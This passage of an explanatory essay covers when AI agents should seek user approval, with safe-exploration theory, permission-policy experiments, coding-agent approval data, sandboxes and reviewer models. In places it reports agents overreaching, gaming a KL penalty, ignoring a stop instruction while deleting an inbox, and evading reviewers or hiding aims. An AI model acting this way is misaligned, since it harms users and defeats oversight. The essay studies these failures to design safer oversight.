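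To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor, again in proportion to their probabilities. It uses them to estimate the mentor's score, and defers if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin. If its worst-case score is 0.5, the mentor's estimated score is 0.9 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, it defers 20% of the time. It always defers if every plan has a worst-case score of zero.

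Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ within a certain limit of computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes the first occurrence by its own action is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

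Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true world $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even recognise it as bad.

The proof uses a hypothetical world that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the hypothetical world's probability is always $c_E$ times the true world's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the hypothetical world stays among the worlds that the agent considers. Any plan that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

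How close $\beta$ must be to 1 depends on the starting probabilities. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both one in a thousand, then 99% protection requires $1-\beta$ to be at most one in 100 million. If the mentor acts alone for a while and that raises the agent's probability for the true world to a half, $1-\beta$ can be 500 times larger. This is another reason to have the user do the work at first while the assistant watches.

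The theorem also covers harmless new events. Paying the gas bill for the first time is as unprecedented as emptying the savings account, so a sufficiently pessimistic assistant leaves both to the user. But it doesn't just copy the user afterwards. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

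Computers can run this agent only with very simple sets of world models, and the theorems give no limit on how often it will defer before the probability falls. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the same properties.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give each action at each step some chance of avoiding catastrophe, instead of assigning probabilities to whole worlds. The product of the chances for the actions the agent takes is the probability that it avoids catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes these chances, because in reality it would see only whether a disaster happened. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do.

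Access to a mentor doesn't by itself make an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

To see why, suppose situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 chance of disaster. Which action is safe varies unpredictably from section to section. If the agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding disaster is only about 1 in 77,000, because the small risks from so many wrong guesses add up.

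The mentor's behaviour in this example is too irregular to learn. To rule it out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a family of possible mentor policies and that the family is simple enough for an agent to learn when no error is fatal. (The technical conditions limit how freely policies in the family can assign actions to situations, and in one version also require some randomness in the situations.)

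They also assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any other situation $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The extra risk from using the answer for $x'$ is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

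The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that don't match the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor on a small, random share of steps and otherwise picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. Before following the policy, it looks for the most similar past case in which the mentor took the action the policy recommends. If that case is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor instead. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check limits the harm from each one because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation.

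Under these assumptions, the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question shrinks towards zero as the planned run gets longer. The expected gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's also shrinks towards zero, as does the total expected harm beyond what the mentor would cause. This limit on total harm is much stronger than the usual guarantee, which covers only the average per step and would let the total keep growing. The agent achieves it by using a stricter similarity test for longer runs.

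An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to worlds with traps and infinitely many states, where the agent must also earn reward. It shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor.

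The agent never observes the chances of catastrophe, and the guarantee covers all suitable sets of chances at once. Some of these sets can encode how likely an action is to lead to particular states. An agent that does well on all of them therefore ends up in much the same states as the mentor and earns much the same reward.

The speed of learning depends heavily on $n$, the number of features needed to say how similar two situations are. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table gives examples, with every other factor in the bound set to 1.

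| Features | Questions in a million steps | Increase in run length that halves the share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 3 | 178,000 | 256 times |
| 10 | 534,000 | About 4 million times |

These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions. But an assistant that takes 200 actions a month would need over 400 years to take a million, so a developer can't use the theorem to predict when a particular user will stop being interrupted.

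### When staying close to an imitation isn't enough

A developer could instead train a model to predict what a trusted human would do, then let the agent pursue its reward as long as it stays close to the model's predictions. Language model developers use a version of this method. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards and a penalty for straying too far from its original predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty may fail to keep a more capable agent safe.

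The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the imitation gives it probability $\rho(a)$, the divergence in bits is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

Suppose the user would never pay a stranger's invoice unchecked, but the imitation gives this a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a divergence of zero from it and still pays one such invoice in a hundred. An agent that always pays has a divergence from the imitation of only $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. But both agents have an infinite divergence from the user, because the formula then divides by the user's probability of paying, which is zero. An agent can therefore be close to an imitation that is close to the user without being close to the user.

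A better imitation would make such gaps smaller in familiar situations, but the main theorem concerns new ones. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitation, which considers every policy that a computer program could follow and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. For each hypothesis about the user, there is a second that predicts the same behavior until some new event occurs, and then predicts whatever earns the most reward. If the event is simple to describe, the second hypothesis needs only a slightly longer program, so its starting probability is only somewhat lower. Everything recorded before the event fits both hypotheses equally well.

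Connecting the payment tool on day 20 could be such an event. The email history fits a careful user, but it also fits one who was careful until the tool arrived and then paid whatever would clear the inbox fastest. The imitation has to give the second hypothesis some probability, and the agent can act as that second user would. After a few such actions, the imitation assigns more probability to further ones, so the penalty almost stops growing. If the program describing the second user is 100 bits longer than the one describing the first, the total penalty is at most about 100 bits, however long the agent continues and however careful the real user is.

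This construction is nearly the same as the one in Cohen and Hutter's proof, where a pessimistic agent holds back because of a twin world in which a new event ruins everything. The twin here is a policy that switches to maximising reward after a new event, and an agent that only has to stay close to an average over hypotheses can exploit that policy. SPIBB avoids this problem when it assigns zero probability to actions missing from the records, but it needs situations to recur.

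More data helps very little. The simplest event that has never happened to an adult takes more words to describe than the simplest one that has never happened to a baby, but new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the largest safe penalty budget also grows extremely slowly.

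They tested part of the argument by training a language model with rewards and a penalty for departing from the predictions of Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The full argument also requires that strategies earning nearly the maximum reward be simple in practice, which the experiment did not settle.

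They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would stay close to a pessimistic imitation of the human that asks for help when it is uncertain what the human would do. An assistant built this way would ask about the first payment, because the user's wishes are unclear from the email history. This avoids the problem in theory, but the pessimistic imitation, like the ideal Bayesian one, is impossible to compute, and nobody had tested an approximation of the combined scheme when the paper appeared.

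### The user as mentor

All three constructions depend on the quality of the mentor. Kosoy's advisor never enters a trap, while the other two guarantees mostly compare the agent with the mentor. A user with a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each decision has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 decisions, so an agent that does nearly as well as that user is not safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

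The mentor in these models also takes or demonstrates actions, whereas the assistant's user mostly approves proposals. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. A user who would never think of moving money through three accounts might still approve each transfer. When the stakes are high, the assistant should therefore ask "How would you handle this?" before it proposes a plan.

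The proofs assume a mentor who answers at once, but a real user may be asleep when their insurance is about to lapse. Plaut describes a 2026 result with Sarah Liaw for an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain, where abstaining earns zero reward. The agent tries actions in situations close to the ones it was trained on and abstains in very unfamiliar ones. Its average regret falls to zero over time, provided that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and the reward for acting worsens gradually as they become less familiar. SafeOpt also needs this kind of gradual change, and a forged invoice violates the condition because it can look almost the same as a real one even though paying it is much worse.

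Current language models can do something similar if the developer tells them when to quit. In an experiment that Plaut also describes, Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools. Instructions to quit under specified conditions, such as when the agent couldn't rule out harm, raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment didn't establish whether the improvement came from quitting or whether any reminder about safety would have worked as well.

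The agent doesn't write messages to the mentor in any of the three constructions, so they don't directly model the incentive to steer the user's answers. The mentor responds to the situation itself, whereas the user often sees only the assistant's description of it. Cohen and Hutter's theorem might still give some protection. If the agent has never deceived the mentor, its first deception would be an unprecedented event, which a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid. But this holds only if deception falls within the theorem's limit on complexity, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent trained on ordinary rewards.

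Finally, the agent needs a way to tell which other situations each of the mentor's answers applies to. Kosoy's agent uses its list of hypotheses and Cohen and Hutter's uses its starting probabilities, while the agent that Plaut and colleagues describe needs a measure of the distance between situations. Their example is a pair of X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which normally pose similar risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, the measure would have to treat the two X-rays as very different.

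The agent doesn't need to know which features make up a good distance measure, but it has to find the nearest past case without error, which Plaut considers unrealistic. He leaves open whether existing novelty detectors come close to computing such a measure.

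## How people answer in practice

The expansion rule treats every yes as a considered judgement, but users sometimes approve a payment while distracted, and that yes is recorded the same way as one given after studying the invoice. Several measurements from 2026 show how people answer an agent's questions, and most are discouraging.

### An experiment with standing rules

The closest test of letting users set permissions in advance is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which compared three ways of supervising an agent. Its 113 participants, who lived in the United States and did not work in software, all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, got its user to the airport and finished the travel plans.

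The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven of them, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks it had been given. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which is called *overreach*. They included buying a lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

One group decided on every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, people in the third group chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" as the rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

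| | Decided on everything | Decided on what the model referred | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on everything. The 14.5-point gap between them and the second group could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

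The rules themselves did little harm because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. The agent therefore asked before most overreaching actions. Of the 148 that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. The next table shows how often participants approved each action when asked.

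| Overreaching action | Decided on everything | Decided on what the model referred | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for 12 dollars | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
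| Buy a lounge pass for 25 dollars | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Selection probably explains part of the last column, because people who strongly disliked an agent reading their messages could choose "Never", and the assistant then didn't ask them. But selection can't explain the first table, which counts every overreaching action whether or not the assistant asked about it. In that table, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in the group with rules and 40% in the group that decided on everything.

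The experiment doesn't show why. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, or they may have assumed that an assistant following their rules would only ask about reasonable things.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, since some travellers are glad of insurance they forgot to ask for. However, participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the day began. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take a certain kind of action and later had to decide on a real proposal to take it. Participants approved 24 of these proposals. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may not have looked closely.

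Reading bank transactions and reading private messages were the only actions involving private information, and neither was necessary. A "Never" rule would have blocked both without blocking anything the assistant needed to do, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "Ask me first". That was understandable, because they couldn't know what the assistant would propose. All three groups said they felt in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

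The session involved no real money or messages and took about 11 minutes. Of the 35 people in the third group, who set rules, 19 joined in a later round of recruitment that put everyone in that group. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between the first and third groups was 25 points, but that comparison includes only 16 people from the third group.

### What the developers of coding agents report

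Developers of coding agents, which write and run software for users, have published far more data on permissions than anyone has for household assistants. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

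An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether users are careful. The rate would be the same if 3% of the agent's proposals were bad and users rejected all of those, or if 22% were bad and users rejected about one in seven of them. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know which proposals are bad.

Anthropic studied how people answer permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

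A vendor produced these figures and published them to support a product that replaces the prompts. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. But the testers caught so few of the dangerous commands that people could do several times better and still miss most of them.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as permitting everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

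OpenAI has seen the same habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex without restrictions. An entry this broad makes the rest of the whitelist irrelevant.

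### Earned trust and habit

People might approve more requests because the agent has done well or because they have stopped reading them. The whitelist is supposed to grow with the agent's record, so the proposal depends on the first reason.

Some of the usage data suggests that people give an agent more freedom as it earns their trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed.

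Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people adjusting their supervision to the agent's performance. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The product also improved over those months, so people may have had less to correct.

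The interruptions are also only partly a sign of oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude Code originally required approvals by default, so some experienced users may just have found the setting that turns them off.

The testers' results look much more like habit, and most testers had probably stopped reading the commands. A record of 50 harmless commands is a good reason to expect a harmless 51st and to check less often, but it doesn't justify approving a plainly dangerous command that one has just read.

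An agent earns trust only for the kinds of action in its record. A user who has approved fifty electricity bills might approve a new payee just as quickly out of habit, because the request appears in the same box with the same green button. The expansion rule can't distinguish habit from earned trust using the record alone, so it would eventually add new payees to the list.

Whether people answer out of habit seems to depend more on the kind of question than on the agent. They apparently think about the questions they regard as theirs to decide. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject the plan 39% of the time. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of those about how to do it to Claude.

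### What asking once got wrong on phones

Phone makers had similar trouble earlier. Android used to show a list of permissions when someone installed an app, and *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that people often overlooked or misunderstood the list. Later versions asked users for permission when an app first requested something, such as the phone's location, and applied the answer to later requests.

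Asking users when an app first requested access was more sensible timing, but their answer still had to cover every later situation. Wijesekera and colleagues (2017) criticised this approach in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* because the first request may come in very different circumstances from later ones. A user who lets an app read their location while they are looking at its map hasn't considered whether it should do so at night with the screen off.

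A standing permission for the payment tool could fail in the same way. On day 20, the user wants the electricity bill paid but has never seen the assistant handle money. If the assistant offers "Always allow payments", many users will accept just to get the bill paid. That permission then also covers invoices the user hadn't considered. Codex is more cautious. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the current session, so even a careless approval expires by the end of the session.

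### The break-even point when users miss errors

The calculation of when to stop asking assumed that the user catches every error. Suppose instead that they catch only a share $c$. With an error rate of $p$ and $H$ minutes of harm per error, a half-minute question now prevents only $cpH$ minutes of harm on average, so acting unasked is better once

$$p<\frac{0.5}{cH}.$$

If the user catches half of the errors, each question is worth half as much, and the limit doubles. Approvals are also weaker evidence, because an option with error rate $p$ has probability $(1-cp)^n$ of passing $n$ questions without a veto, instead of $(1-p)^n$, where $c$ is the share of errors the user catches. The table shows both effects for an error that takes ten minutes to fix.

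| Share of errors the user catches | Error rate below which asking isn't worth it | Approvals needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 59 |
| Half | 10% | 119 |
| 13.6%, as in the testers' experiment | 37% | About 440 |
| 5%, as after 50 prompts | Any rate | About 1,200 |

The two effects cancel if the developer applies the break-even rule mechanically. With a user who catches half of the errors, the limit is 10%, and it again takes 59 approvals to show that the error rate is below it. The assistant would stop asking after the same six weeks, although up to one payment in ten might be wrong. It would stop because the question no longer protects the user enough to be worth answering, which doesn't mean the payments are safe.

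A developer who wants an error rate below 5% has to collect more answers, but each extra question makes the user less attentive. If attention falls as it did in the testers' sessions, the user will give most of the 440 answers while catching only one error in 20, so 440 won't be enough.

The formula also assumes that the user is equally likely to catch every error. Real users are likely to miss certain kinds of error every time. Someone who can't tell a forged invoice from a genuine one will approve all the forgeries, and collecting more of their approvals won't reveal the problem.

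So the developer needs to estimate $c$, and can do so by copying the experiment. With the user's agreement, the assistant would occasionally propose an obviously wrong payment that it would never send to a bank. If the user approves half of these, their other approvals should count for half as much.

### Whether agents keep to the answers

A user's careful answer has no effect if the agent forgets or ignores it. In early 2026, a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

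Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents learn how much their users want to be asked, told and consulted. They simulated four users, based on characters from two television comedies with the names and places changed. Each user had preferences on 14 matters, such as how far the agent should act on its own, with separate settings for work and private life. The agent worked for each user through 99 sessions over four months. Users never named a setting and only reacted to what the agent did, for instance by complaining about an unwanted reminder. The user changed a preference five times, each time after something went wrong.

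The researchers then put the agents in situations where they had to choose a setting. The table gives averages over four language models. Three of the memory systems searched past sessions for relevant material, while the fourth kept a running file of notes that the agent read in full.

| What the agent had | Correct setting | Correct for both work and private life, where these differed | Correct before and after a change |
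|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| The three searching systems | About 50% | 20% to 22% | 11% to 15% |
| A file of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

An agent choosing at random would have been right 45.2% of the time, so these agents learned very little from months of feedback. The systems that used search recalled which tasks the agent had done and with whom, but they supplied a usable preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases. In two cases the researchers examined closely, all three systems had stored the user's complaint but failed to find it.

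The file of notes helped, but it also led agents to apply preferences where they didn't belong. One user asked the agent to handle personal tasks one at a time, and the agent then did the same at work, where the user wanted related tasks grouped. Permissions could also spread this way. An assistant allowed to send routine messages to colleagues without asking may start writing to the user's family.

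Agents did much better when the researchers told them the setting outright, choosing correctly in nearly every case, but they didn't always act on that choice. On the five settings that agents found hardest to carry out, correct choices rose from 33% without memory to 96%, but the share of replies that followed the setting well rose only from 24% to 59%. For example, when the setting called for careful questioning, agents mostly asked too little and guessed the missing facts.

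The users were simulated, and most of the preferences concerned manners, not safety. In *PrefIx*, an earlier test by the same group (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents that took account of such preferences scored 7.6% higher on user experience, which suggests that getting them right is still worthwhile. For permissions, the practical lesson is to store the whitelist as explicit rules and have ordinary code enforce them. The agent can use its memory to help phrase a question, but not to decide whether the user has already answered it.

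### Fewer questions

Asking people fewer questions isn't enough to make them careful about what they approve. On the simulated day, people who saw about 11 questions blocked less overreach than people who saw 18. The groups differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that fewer questions make people careless.

There is more evidence for asking at a better moment. Users reject many plans, and blind and low-vision participants chose options that suited them better when the Morae agent paused at a real choice and gave them the details. Neither result shows that people would notice a dangerous step, because people also reject plans that are merely clumsy. Still, the assistant would do better to present the month's payments as one editable plan, with anything unusual at the top, than to ask ten separate questions.

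### Rules that decide in advance

A "Never" rule works even if the user stops paying attention. On the simulated day, the 16 "Never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but they also blocked 11 necessary ones. The categories were too broad, since "spend money" covered both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit for one company, would help, and the assistant can suggest them based on the user's answers.

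To apply rules about consequences, a system also has to know which tools have which consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a language model that reads a tool's description and decides whether the tool spends, sends, deletes and so on. With a simulated "Never" rule for each kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. When it asked the user about doubtful cases, it failed to stop 11% and wrongly stopped 7%. A developer should therefore check the model's labels on payment tools by hand.

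### Sandboxes

A sandbox avoids most approval requests by making most actions harmless. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, where the agent could read files and make changes only in a permitted folder. The other 720 would have needed approval.

Sandboxing is the most dependable remedy where it applies, because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention or on a model's judgement. It suits programming, since most of the work is on files that can be restored. Anthropic notes that sandboxes need new settings for each new capability and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A payment always requires access outside the sandbox, so the nearest equivalent for a household is a separate account holding only the month's bill money, which limits the loss however many payments someone carelessly approves.

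### A second model as reviewer

Both companies now offer a second model that reviews risky actions in the user's place. In the testers' experiment, Claude Code's reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and would have allowed only six that they refused. Combining the testers' refusals with auto mode's would therefore have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

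Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

At OpenAI, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. In separate tests with artificial examples, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer was sometimes misled by testers and offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

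The reviewer in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When developers put the explanations and the tool output back in, the reviewer got worse at catching real cases of overreach. This supports the earlier suggestion that an agent shouldn't word its own requests to the user.

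An early version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to clean up some proposed changes to a program as permission to overwrite their history, or took one earlier approval as covering a later action. The reviewer had to guess what an approval covered, and attempts to fix this with better instructions had drawbacks that outweighed the benefits.

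If the payment assistant had an explicit whitelist, with entries such as "this electricity company, up to 80 euros", the reviewer wouldn't have to work out from old conversations whether the user had agreed to a new payee. It could look for signs that the bill is forged or disputed and refer doubtful ones to the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and these surely include a payment of 2,500 euros. For such payments, the assistant could ask the user to type in the amount and the payee from the original invoice, which is difficult to do without looking at it.
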